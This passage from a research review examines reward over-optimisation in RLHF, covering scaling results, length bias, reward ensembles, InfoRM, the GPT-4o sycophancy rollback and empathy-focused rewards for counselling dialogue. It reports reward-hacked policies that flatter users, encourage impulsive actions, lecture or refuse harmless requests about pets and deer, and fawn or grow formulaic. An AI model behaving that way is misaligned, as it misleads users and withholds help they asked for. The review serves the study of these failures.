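Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies trained against them lost less quality later on. The larger of the two policies tested gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and acted much like early stopping, although the team warns that this could depend on their settings. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and the collections of supportive replies described earlier are not much larger than that.

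These results don't mean that every imperfect reward leads to over-optimisation. Suppose a reward equals true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any increase in the score is real, so quality never falls as the score rises. Quality falls only when the reward is wrong in a more systematic way. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on answers for which longer was better, which keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping. They think errors of this kind, on replies unlike those in the training data, caused most of the decline.

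Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't depend on how anyone builds the reward model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of human comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among replies, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit. More data raises the limit slowly. With p set to 1, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ, so a hundred times the data raises the limit by about 24%.

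Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation in peak quality, although plain log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others, so a comparison between two condolences gives no information about a similar third one. Real reward models rely on such similarities, so the formula is better at predicting how the limit changes with M than at predicting its exact value.

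### Length as a shortcut

Gao and colleagues' example of length was realistic, since they had seen optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better. Preference rewards also led to needlessly long answers in Li and colleagues' experiment and in the Echo-N1 project.

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much length contributes to apparent success. Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a preference reward model, and an LLM judge preferred its answers to those of the SFT model 82.2% of the time. After a statistical correction for length, this fell to 72.7%, so length accounts for nearly a third of the lead over an even split. The paper also cites a more worrying result from Singhal and colleagues, who found that PPO with a reward based only on length could do about as well as PPO with a learned reward model.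 If that is right, the evaluations probably favoured length too.

Penalising length doesn't do much for quality. When Wang and Xiong added a length penalty, the raw win rate dropped to 76.6% and the corrected one to 71.0%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Excess length may be the easiest flaw to notice, and a policy that can no longer gain by writing more can still gain from another flaw.

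Wang and Xiong's own method adds a second reward to the preference score. A language model explains why the better reply in each pair is better, then turns its explanations into a short list of rules. During training, an LLM judge checks each new reply against the rules, and the second reward is the share of rules the reply satisfies. This raised the length-corrected win rate to 77.0%. However, the judge was instructed to pass a reply only if it was also concise, which may explain part of the gain.

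### Making a preference reward harder to exploit

One way to detect a reward model's errors is to train several models and see where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

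Suppose five models score a rambling reply to the dog owner at 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a good condolence at 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. The rambling reply has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.5, but the condolence has the higher minimum, 1.4 to 1. The condolence also wins, by 1.50 to 0.52, if half the variance is subtracted from each average.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation under best-of-n, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to keep the gold score from falling. A single reward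 model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited how much the policy improved. The main experiments used reward models of only 44 million parameters. An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share, and five models trained on the same pairs may well all score long replies too highly.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove such habits from the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model can use any feature that helps it predict the choices in its training data. Their model, InfoRM, passes each reply through a narrow internal layer. Training rewards this layer for keeping information that predicts which reply people chose and penalizes it for keeping anything else. This is meant to filter out features like length that only happen to accompany good replies.

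The team trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and had GPT-4 compare the results. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM-trained policy won and lost; the rest were ties. The prompts come from a helpfulness dataset in the first three columns and a harmlessness dataset in the last.

| Starting model | Against standard reward | Against standard reward with KL penalty | Against average of an ensemble | Harmlessness: against standard reward with KL penalty |
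|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 – 13.9 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 49.2 – 15.3 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 – 20.1 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 37.3 – 21.3 | 25.1 – 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 – 8.6 | 70.5 – 9.1 | 40.3 – 20.2 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 – 13.4 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 34.8 – 22.0 | 29.7 – 37.8 |

InfoRM is clearly ahead on helpfulness, though its lead over the ensemble is smaller. On harmlessness, an ordinary reward with a well-tuned KL penalty does about as well as InfoRM. But for both Llama models, InfoRM's lead on helpfulness is larger over the policy trained with the penalty than over the one trained without it, so the penalty seems to have limited useful changes as well as harmful ones.

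The printed examples show what the standard reward had encouraged. When asked about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, the policy refused and lectured the user on ethical principles. It also refused to explain how to leave food out for wild deer, then repeatedly urged the user to reach out for support. Other hacked replies in the paper run on too long. An answer about odd Christmas traditions ends in a long string of good wishes, and one about soil for cacti goes on to discuss moving succulents outdoors. Caution and warmth are good in moderation, which is presumably why the reward model had learned to favour them. A supportive dialogue model would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because "please reach out for support" is so often acceptable.

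Miao and colleagues also found that hacked replies were far from the SFT model's replies in InfoRM's narrow layer. Adding this distance as an extra penalty improved results further, particularly on harmlessness. The share of distant replies rose sharply as hacking began, so it can also be used to detect hacking. When the team stopped training at that point, even the standard reward produced a better policy than it did with a KL penalty.

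The standard reward model and InfoRM were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from their own training datasets (73.6% and 73.7% on helpfulness for Llama2). This is further evidence that such accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reward will stay reliable during training. But GPT-4's preferences may have their own bias. One test prompt asks how to comfort a friend whose dog has died. All four policies answered with numbered lists of tips, and the comments praise InfoRM's as comprehensive while faulting the others for lack of detail. A list is a fair answer to someone who asks for advice, but applying the same standard to replies to the bereaved owner would favour a comprehensive list of tips, which a good reward should discourage.

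Developers can also keep collecting preferences on the policy's newest replies and retrain the reward model on them before the policy exploits its errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

### The GPT-4o update

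The best-known failure of this kind in a widely used product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

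OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable replies. Other changes, including one to how the model uses its memory of past conversations, may also have contributed.

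OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the evaluation and trial results. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to quantify.

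An ensemble or a narrow layer might not have helped here. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a reward model that predicts this is correct, and five such models would make the same prediction. The mistake is using the rating to measure what is good for the user. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this mismatch between labels and what people want. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, since both depended largely on whether people liked the replies at the time. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gives much the same diagnosis and admits it focused too much on short-term feedback.

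The episode matters because it involved a leading model with real users, while most of the other evidence comes from small models and simulated judges. But OpenAI published no training curves or reward weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it trained the model too long on an acceptable reward or used the wrong reward from the start.

### A reward with a known maximum

A cosine reward would not have favoured flattery unless the reference replies were flattering. It also cannot exceed 1, so a flaw in the encoder can let a bad reply score as high as the reference but never higher. In the earlier calculation, the rambling reply came to dominate because it scored 1.5 while good condolences scored 1. If its score had been capped at 1, the two replies would have kept their starting odds of 1 to 99 at every value of β.

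That protection covers only the reference and close paraphrases. A kind reply that takes another approach might have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the reference while a vague one has 0.8. With a weak penalty, training would then favour the vague reply as strongly as training on a preference reward favours replies that the preference model overrates.

The same formula suggests where further training leads. Suppose the reference has 25 tokens and the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.2, so the chance of writing the whole reference is about e⁻⁴⁰. Suppose also that a stock condolence has a probability of e⁻⁶ (about 1 in 400) and a cosine of 0.8, because it is moderately close to many different condolences. The best policy makes the reference more likely than the stock reply only if the difference in reward divided by β, or 0.2/β, exceeds 40 − 6 = 34, which requires β to be below about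 0.006. With the common setting of 0.04, the policy would settle on the stock reply. With no penalty, it might eventually copy the references for its training prompts, but it would have no reference to copy for a new message.

The ceiling on cosine similarity doesn't stop training, because GRPO would keep magnifying any tiny differences in similarity among replies that nearly match the reference.

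Rewards based on references have gone wrong in milder ways, as with Plashchinsky's repetitive sad rewrites and the repeated "Certainly!" from Chang and colleagues' models. These cases don't show whether quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, as in Gao and colleagues' curve. The similarity experiments described earlier don't show this either, because they mostly compare finished models or plot the reward itself during training.

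Their design would adapt easily. A team could train one starting policy twice with the same algorithm and no KL penalty, once on a cosine reward and once on a preference reward, and save copies at matching distances from the starting policy. The judge would have to be independent of both rewards. A larger preference model, the usual gold standard, would probably share some of the smaller one's biases and so score the preference-trained copies too highly. Human raters would be better, ideally people who have been in the situation described. With eight copies from each run, 200 messages and three raters per reply, the study would need 9,600 ratings, which is expensive but feasible.

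The messages should be ones whose references neither policy saw in training, so that copying isn't mistaken for skill. The team could also vary the encoder's size and the quality of the references, as Gao and colleagues varied the size and data of their proxies. If quality levelled off near the standard of the references, the reward's known maximum would be a real safeguard. If quality rose and then fell, that would point to blind spots in the encoder. If it fell from the start, that would suggest the references were worse than what the policy could already write.

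## Whether preference-trained rewards lower empathy and emotion matching

A policy's responses can become wordier without losing empathy, or more accurate but colder. The worry about preference rewards is that annotators favour complete, well-organised answers, so a policy trained on their choices might give a grieving person information when it should offer comfort.

The experiment proposed above, which trains the same starting policy on each of the two rewards, would test this directly if it also measured empathy and emotion matching before and after training. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, though a small one could easily have been missed. The evidence below is therefore indirect. Some of it covers empathy under a preference reward and some covers emotion under other rewards, but none of it compares the two rewards on the same model.

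### The nearest experiments

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses both kinds of signal. It trains a spoken dialogue system with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. One set of 51,100 pairs covers the quality of what the system says, and another set of 21,600 covers emotion. For the emotion pairs, an encoder compares the emotion in each spoken candidate with the emotion in a recording of a human reply. The closest and furthest candidates form a pair if the gap between them is large enough.

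This method is effectively a similarity reward for emotion. Both members of each emotion pair contain exactly the same words, so the system can learn from them to sound sadder or brighter, but not to offer condolences instead of advice. We can therefore infer little about written dialogue from this method.

*Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) rewards a policy for the level of empathy in its replies. It trains on EmpatheticDialogues, in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the policy's replies overlapped with the human ones about as much as those of T5, an older language model. An empathy reward therefore need not make a policy's wording less like a human's, but the test measured only word overlap, not whether the emotions matched.

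Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, ran roughly half of the missing experiment as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 messages from EmpatheticDialogues, using a general-purpose preference reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. A language model then judged the trained model on EQ-Bench3, a set of complicated social situations. Each quality in the table is scored out of 20, and the overall score is out of 100.

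| Training | Demonstrated empathy | Warmth | Humanlikeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 60.1 |
| SFT on human replies | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 38.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o mini's replies | 12.2 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 58.8 |
| Preference reward model | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 62.3 |

Contrary to the worry, the preference reward raised all of these scores, even though the Skywork preference data consist largely of information seeking and coding. But the gains are small. When Wang and colleagues tested the untrained model eight times and kept its best result, the overall score reached 61.6, so chance variation could explain much of the overall gain. Demonstrated empathy stayed at 12.6 in that check, so its rise to 13.4 after training seems less likely to be due to chance.

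The short training run and the penalty on replies longer than 768 tokens may also have limited how much the policy could over-optimise.

Fine-tuning on the dataset's human replies cut demonstrated empathy by half. An embedding-similarity reward would have used those replies as references. If someone completed the experiment on this dataset, the preference reward might perform better only because the references were poor.

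### A counselling policy trained on psychologists' preferences

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) followed a policy for long enough to see a decline. Their reward model should reward empathy, because its roughly 30,000 training examples derive from clinical psychologists' annotations. The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, larger than most in this field, and had already been fine-tuned for clinical work. They trained it to write the counsellor's next reply in real conversations for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 conversations per step.

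To check whether a rising reward meant better counselling, Baldo and colleagues used the MindEval benchmark. A language model plays each of 50 patients for ten turns, and a judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Empathy is not one of the criteria, and the closest is therapeutic relationship and alliance.

The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. In the next table, the late scores are averages over several saved copies of the policy from steps 150 to 200. The last column shows a second run with the team's own method, Dynalize.

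| MindEval criterion | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, late | Dynalize, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

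The policy mainly became formulaic. AI-specific communication quality, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases and templates, fell by 0.77 points and accounts for about half of the overall decline. Therapeutic alliance, which covers the policy's relationship with the patient, fell by 0.25 points.

The size of the decline is uncertain because measuring from the peak, the highest of many noisy scores, exaggerates the fall. The Dynalize run fell by 0.08 from its own peak, which gives a rough idea of how much of the decline this effect might explain. When two other language models rated the same conversations, their scores fell by 0.26 and 0.50, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge model. But a fall from the peak doesn't show that the final policy was less warm than the one before training.

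The clearest symptom was that the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Opening one reply this way is harmless, and the reward model scored each reply separately in this run, so it could not penalize repetition across replies. The MindEval judge reads the whole conversation and can detect the repetition.

Many of the late replies were not cold. In one printed example, a person worried about a sick grandfather says that all they can do is pray. The reply from the policy trained on the reward model alone begins "Okay, I hear you", lists the person's troubles, describes prayer as their way of taking care of themselves, and asks whether they would like to change the subject or carry on. The Dynalize policy replies that it is glad they have prayer and asks what they are praying for.

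An EPITOME-style empathy classifier might well score the longer reply higher, since that reply names and interprets the person's situation. An empathy score could therefore have risen while the alliance score fell, but this is a guess because Baldo and colleagues did not compute an empathy score.

### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize keeps the preference reward model and subtracts points for bad habits that the policy picks up along the way:

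1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies. It sees the reward model's score for each and whether that score was above the average for its group.
2. It looks for a flaw that the reward model seems to favour and describes the flaw as a penalty. The flaw must appear in replies to at least two different conversations, and another check discards any penalty that overlaps with an existing one.
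3. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the current list of penalties.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

The reward for each reply is then:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy writes two replies to the bereaved dog owner. The long one opens with "Okay", restates the message over four sentences and asks three questions at once. The other is a short condolence. The reward model scores the long reply 1.6 and the condolence 1.0, so without penalties, training would favour the long reply. If the long reply triggers three penalties, its reward drops to 0.1 and training favours the condolence.

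The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Several are for unwanted information, such as explaining how a breathing exercise affects the nervous system when nobody asked. Others are for techniques that counsellors use to show understanding: restating the person's words at length, crediting them with an insight they haven't claimed, or repeatedly reassuring them that they needn't do an exercise perfectly. The policy seems to have overdone both information and support, so the decline doesn't seem to come simply from information replacing emotional support.

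At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it, while the reward model's score was only slightly lower with Dynalize, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. The method also helped in creative writing, where training on a preference reward alone had made the policy put the word "galactic" into almost every story.

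Part of the improvement in counselling may be circular. The instructions for writing penalties mention formulaic openings and templated structure, which MindEval's AI-specific criterion also marks down. GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. The two other judges still put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, so bias in GLM 5.2's judging can't account for the whole lead. But the evaluation used no human ratings or real patients.

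Some of the penalties are also debatable. One discourages the policy from introducing an observation with a phrase that invites the person to correct it, but many counsellors would use such a phrase on purpose. A language model that penalizes this tentativeness as padding could make a policy brisker than a psychologist would like.

The method also cannot prevent a habit from starting. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered it.

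### Why retraining and longer conversations did not prevent the decline

If a reward model favours certain flaws, the natural remedy is to retrain it on examples that mark them as flaws. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 preference pairs from replies that the policy had written during training. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalties and was in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores. The rejected reply answered the same message but triggered at least one penalty. The team added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model and started again.

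The MindEval score rose and fell as before. Most of the penalties in this run differed from the earlier ones, so the policy had mostly replaced its old ways of exploiting the reward with new ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it did not help predict how the new model would behave.

How the team chose the new pairs may have limited the remedy. Every preferred reply had to score well under the original reward model, so the new model learned about the listed flaws but also picked up the original's other preferences. Pairs chosen from scratch by psychologists might have worked better, though the policy could still have found errors that nobody had thought to label.

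Training on whole conversations also seemed promising because the reward model could in principle penalize repeated replies, such as a fourth "Okay" in a row. A language model played the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for the whole conversation.

Giving the reward model a longer context did not prevent the decline either. The policy again learned to ask several questions at once and offer lists of options. The reward model's training data probably included few conversations in which a counsellor kept repeating the same habit, so it didn't learn to use the longer context to penalise repetition.

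Dynalize kept MindEval scores higher in both experiments. The results suggest that the decline came from over-optimising an imperfect reward, because the policy improved before it got worse and exploited whichever flaws remained in the reward. They don't show that psychologists prefer formulaic replies.

### Emotional flattening in summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning from human preferences removes emotion from text. They trained Llama and Mistral models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier. Their main measure is sentiment variance, or how widely the scores differ across the summaries.

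The team reports that preference training reduces this variance by 30 to 40%, but the paper's results show a much wider range, depending on the weight of the KL penalty. The percentages below are calculated from the variances in the paper.

| Training | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.210 | – |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO, KL weight 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
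| PPO, KL weight 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The direction of this trend is puzzling, because a heavier KL penalty should keep the variance closer to the SFT model's 0.210, not push it further away. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the trend to the penalty suppressing rare, emotional words, but the penalty works by keeping the trained model's word probabilities close to the SFT model's. If the SFT model uses emotional words, the penalty should help preserve them. An error in the training code or the measurement seems at least as likely as the proposed mechanism.

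As evidence for the mechanism, the paper attributes about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the KL penalty. But that figure is the negative share of the KL penalty's own influence, not its share of all suppression, because the positive and negative shares in the underlying table add up to one for each part of the training objective. The team's earlier paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), does calculate the penalty's share of the total and reports 62%.

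The two papers are hard to reconcile in other ways. The earlier one defines sentiment variance within a single text and the later one across a dataset. After preference training, the variance for English is 0.54 in one of the earlier paper's tables and 0.121 in the later paper. Both papers report that preference training suppresses emotion more in Finnish and Hungarian than in English. The earlier paper's figures support this, but in the later paper the Finnish and Hungarian summaries have higher variance than the English ones. The later paper doesn't give each language's variance before preference training, which could explain the difference.

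A small human evaluation is more persuasive than these calculations. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the preference-trained ones more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for the SFT summaries. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.62). The result makes some emotional flattening plausible in this task, but 50 pairs can't establish how common it is or what causes it.

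The result may not apply to dialogue. A summary of an angry post should convey the anger, but a reply to an angry person usually shouldn't be angry. Low sentiment variance also doesn't necessarily mean that replies are neutral. If a policy answered every message with the same tender condolence, its sentiment variance would be close to zero even though every reply expressed emotion. A study of emotional flattening in dialogue would need to measure how strongly each reply expresses emotion as well as how much the replies differ.

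### Rewarding empathy directly

If general preferences carry too little information about empathy, developers can reward empathy itself. Wang and colleagues' own method, PERM, asks an LLM judge to score three aspects of each exchange. *Resonation* is how well the policy understands the person, judged from an analysis it writes before replying. *Expression* is how well the reply conveys that understanding. *Reception* is how the person would probably feel on reading the reply. The three scores combine as a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

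empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

With scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.4, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. A warm, perceptive reply that leaves the person feeling ignored therefore earns little. A further score, from the viewpoint of a bystander, covers clarity, accuracy and freedom from flattery:

total reward = empathy reward − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

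If the bystander score is 0.8, the total in this example is 0.3.

On EQ-Bench3, PERM raised demonstrated empathy from 12.6 to 14.3 and the overall score from 60.1 to 66.6, clearly more than the general preference reward did. But PERM and the benchmark both use LLM judges with written criteria, so their criteria for what empathy sounds like may partly overlap.

The human results are less clear-cut. In a study with 68 participants, people preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's for empathy in 62.5% of comparisons on EmpatheticDialogues messages. Against the policy trained with the general preference reward, PERM won 50% of comparisons on these messages, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and 66.7% on the harder EQ-Bench3 situations. So on ordinary emotional messages, people did not detect less empathy in the policy trained with the general preference reward than in the one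 trained with a reward designed for empathy. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that preference training inevitably makes dialogue cold.

An empathy reward can also make a model worse overall. When Wang and colleagues removed the bystander score, demonstrated empathy rose further, from 14.3 to 14.6, and warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1. But the score for balancing emotional understanding with practical help fell from 13.4 to 12.5, and the overall score fell to 64.9. The policy had begun to fawn on users instead of helping them, which the empathy score alone would not have shown.

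*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a reward that combined empathy, length and general quality. Training made the policy more empathetic, but it also recalled fewer facts, contradicted its own beliefs more often under pressure, and became slightly more sycophantic. The experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, it suggests that rewarding empathy does not correct sycophancy, a serious limitation given the flattery that followed the GPT-4o update. A developer would have to reward honest disagreement separately.

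### Three explanations for a fall

If the direct test showed that the preference-trained policy had lost empathy or matched users' emotions less well, there would be at least three possible explanations, with different remedies.

The preference data might favour informative replies over empathetic ones. Annotators who were not part of the conversation may choose the reply that looks most useful, and the reward model would then accurately reproduce their preference. More data of the same kind would not help. The developer would need comparisons from people who had wanted comfort.

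Over-optimisation could lower empathy even if the annotators valued it, for example by teaching the policy to write replies with four reassurances and three questions. Echo-N1's scalar reward failed through over-optimisation, driving replies to the length limit. In such cases, stopping training earlier or adding penalties would help more than replacing the annotators.

The third possibility is that the policy improved but the metric did not reflect it, which can happen when a score measures how closely replies match the user's emotion. In the earlier example, if training replaced a reply that only shared the dog owner's grief with a calmer one like the reference, the match would drop from 0.88 to 0.35, although many people would prefer the calmer reply.

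Researchers could distinguish these explanations with three measurements. First, they would collect messages from people in difficulty, write one informative and one comforting reply of similar length to each, and ask the senders which they prefer. Second, they would score the same pairs with the reward model before any policy training. Third, they would save copies of the policy during training, have people talk with each copy and rate its empathy, and compute the automatic scores for the same conversations.

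| Explanation | Reward model on the prepared pairs | Users' empathy ratings during training | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data favour information | Often picks information when the sender wanted comfort | Fall from early on | Falls |
| Over-optimisation | Mostly agrees with the senders | Rise, then fall | Rises, then falls, or keeps rising if it has the same flaws |
| Faulty metric | Mostly agrees with the senders | Hold steady or rise | Falls |

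The users' ratings matter most. If they hold steady while the automatic score falls, the problem is the metric. If they fall, the prepared pairs show whether the reward model was wrong from the start or only about the replies that training produced. For emotion matching, an easy preliminary check is to compute the score twice, once with the user's emotion as the target and once with the reference reply's. If the first score falls and the second rises, that would suggest that the policy's replies had become calmer in much the same way as the reference replies.

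The causes may also combine. A mild preference for information in the data might do no harm early in training but dominate as the policy moves further from its starting point. The timing of a fall is therefore evidence of its cause, but not proof. The prepared pairs should include some where the senders only narrowly preferred comfort.

The existing studies suggest, though not conclusively, that over-optimisation is the better explanation. Training on psychologists' preferences improved counselling at first and worsened it later, and a general preference reward slightly raised empathy in a short training run. Neither result would be expected if preference data worked against empathy from the start. But the two studies used different models, data and tests, and neither measured emotion matching, so the possibility that the metric is faulty remains almost untested.

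Whether preference-trained rewards appear to lower empathy could depend entirely on the empathy score used. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate replies to the same question and checked how often automatic scores ranked them in the same order. GPT-4o agreed with people in 78% of comparisons, while an existing measure of warmth agreed in only 31%. People's ratings differed widely, but they tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. Comparing replies from saved copies of the policy would therefore be more reliable than averaging ratings.

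A fall in empathy might also have nothing to do with the reward. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without altering their tone. On a five-point score for empathy in answers to counselling questions, Llama fell from 3.47 to 3.25, Qwen3 from 3.95 to 3.04 and a DeepSeek model from 3.55 to 3.19. When the team rewrote the same conversations to sound warm, all three models scored above their starting points. GPT-4o did the scoring and the test contains only 100 different questions, but the falls after training on the unaltered conversations show that further training can lower measured empathy even without a preference reward.

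The direct test therefore needs a third copy of the policy, trained on the same messages for the same number of steps but with random rewards. If its empathy fell as much as the preference-trained copy's, the preference reward would not have caused the drop.

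## Whether closeness to one human reply makes a good reply

A similarity reward depends on what one person happened to write, not on annotators' preferences, so their taste for complete, well-organised answers can't affect it. In reply to the message about the dog, one person might offer sympathy and ask what he was like, another might explain how to arrange a cremation, and a third might describe losing a dog of their own. All three replies could be good, but a reward based on any one of them will give the other two low scores.

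Some of this unfairness evens out over thousands of messages, because comfort scores well on some and advice on others. But a short derivation shows that the unfairness that remains can favour a reply nobody would have written.

### Why the average reply can score best

Suppose that people answer a message in various ways, and that the reference reply y* is one of their answers, chosen at random. If every vector has length 1, the cosine is the dot product, and the expected reward for a reply y is:

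E[f(y) · f(y*)] = f(y) · E[f(y*)] = f(y) · m

Here m is the average of the vectors of all the replies people might have written. Since f(y) always has length 1, the expected reward is highest when f(y) points in the same direction as m, and its maximum is the length of m.

Suppose half the people would comfort the dog owner and half would give advice, and the vectors for comfort and advice are at right angles. A comforting reply scores 1 when the reference is comforting and 0 when it is advice, so it averages 0.5. Advice also averages 0.5. A reply whose vector lies halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so it averages 0.71. The reward therefore favours a blend over either of the replies people would give.

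By the same algebra, the expected cosine between two independently chosen human replies is m · m, the square of m's length. If that length is 0.6, a human reply scores 0.36 on average, while a reply in the average direction would score 0.6. The ratio between these scores grows as people's replies differ more.

In a real dataset, each message usually has only one reference reply, which a policy could in principle memorise. But for a new message about a dead pet, the policy can't predict which kind of reply the reference would have been. It can only learn what scores well across similar messages.

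The derivation concerns vectors, and there may be no sentence whose vector lies at the halfway point. A reply that offers comfort and then advice might come close, or the advice might dominate its vector. Such a blend isn't necessarily bad, since many people would welcome a condolence with one useful suggestion. The greater risk is a vague reply, such as a stock condolence, that is moderately close to everything.

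If the policy can't write anything near the average, it will tend to write the most common kind of reply. Suppose 60% of references comfort and 40% advise, so that comfort scores 0.6 and advice 0.4. Under the older formula for the best policy, with a KL weight of 0.04 and equal starting odds, the policy would write comfort about 148 times as often as advice. A similarity reward can therefore suppress a minority's preferred reply, much as a preference reward does. SFT maximises the probability of the references, so its best policy would write comfort 60% of the time and advice 40%.

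Reshaping the cosine can remove the blend's advantage. The next table gives expected rewards when comfort and advice are equally likely, first with their vectors at right angles and then with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The threshold is 0.5, as in the earlier example. The last row assumes the developer has one reference of each kind and scores the reply only against the closer one.

| Reward | Right angles: comfort or advice | Right angles: blend | Cosine 0.6: comfort or advice | Cosine 0.6: blend |
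|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Cosine above a threshold | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Fourth power of the cosine | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Closer of two references | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The threshold and the fourth power both favour a definite reply when the two kinds are far apart. When the kinds are closer together, the blend scores higher again. Real encoders often give high cosines even to texts that differ in important ways. Only the last reward favours a definite reply in both cases.

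### What the vector leaves out

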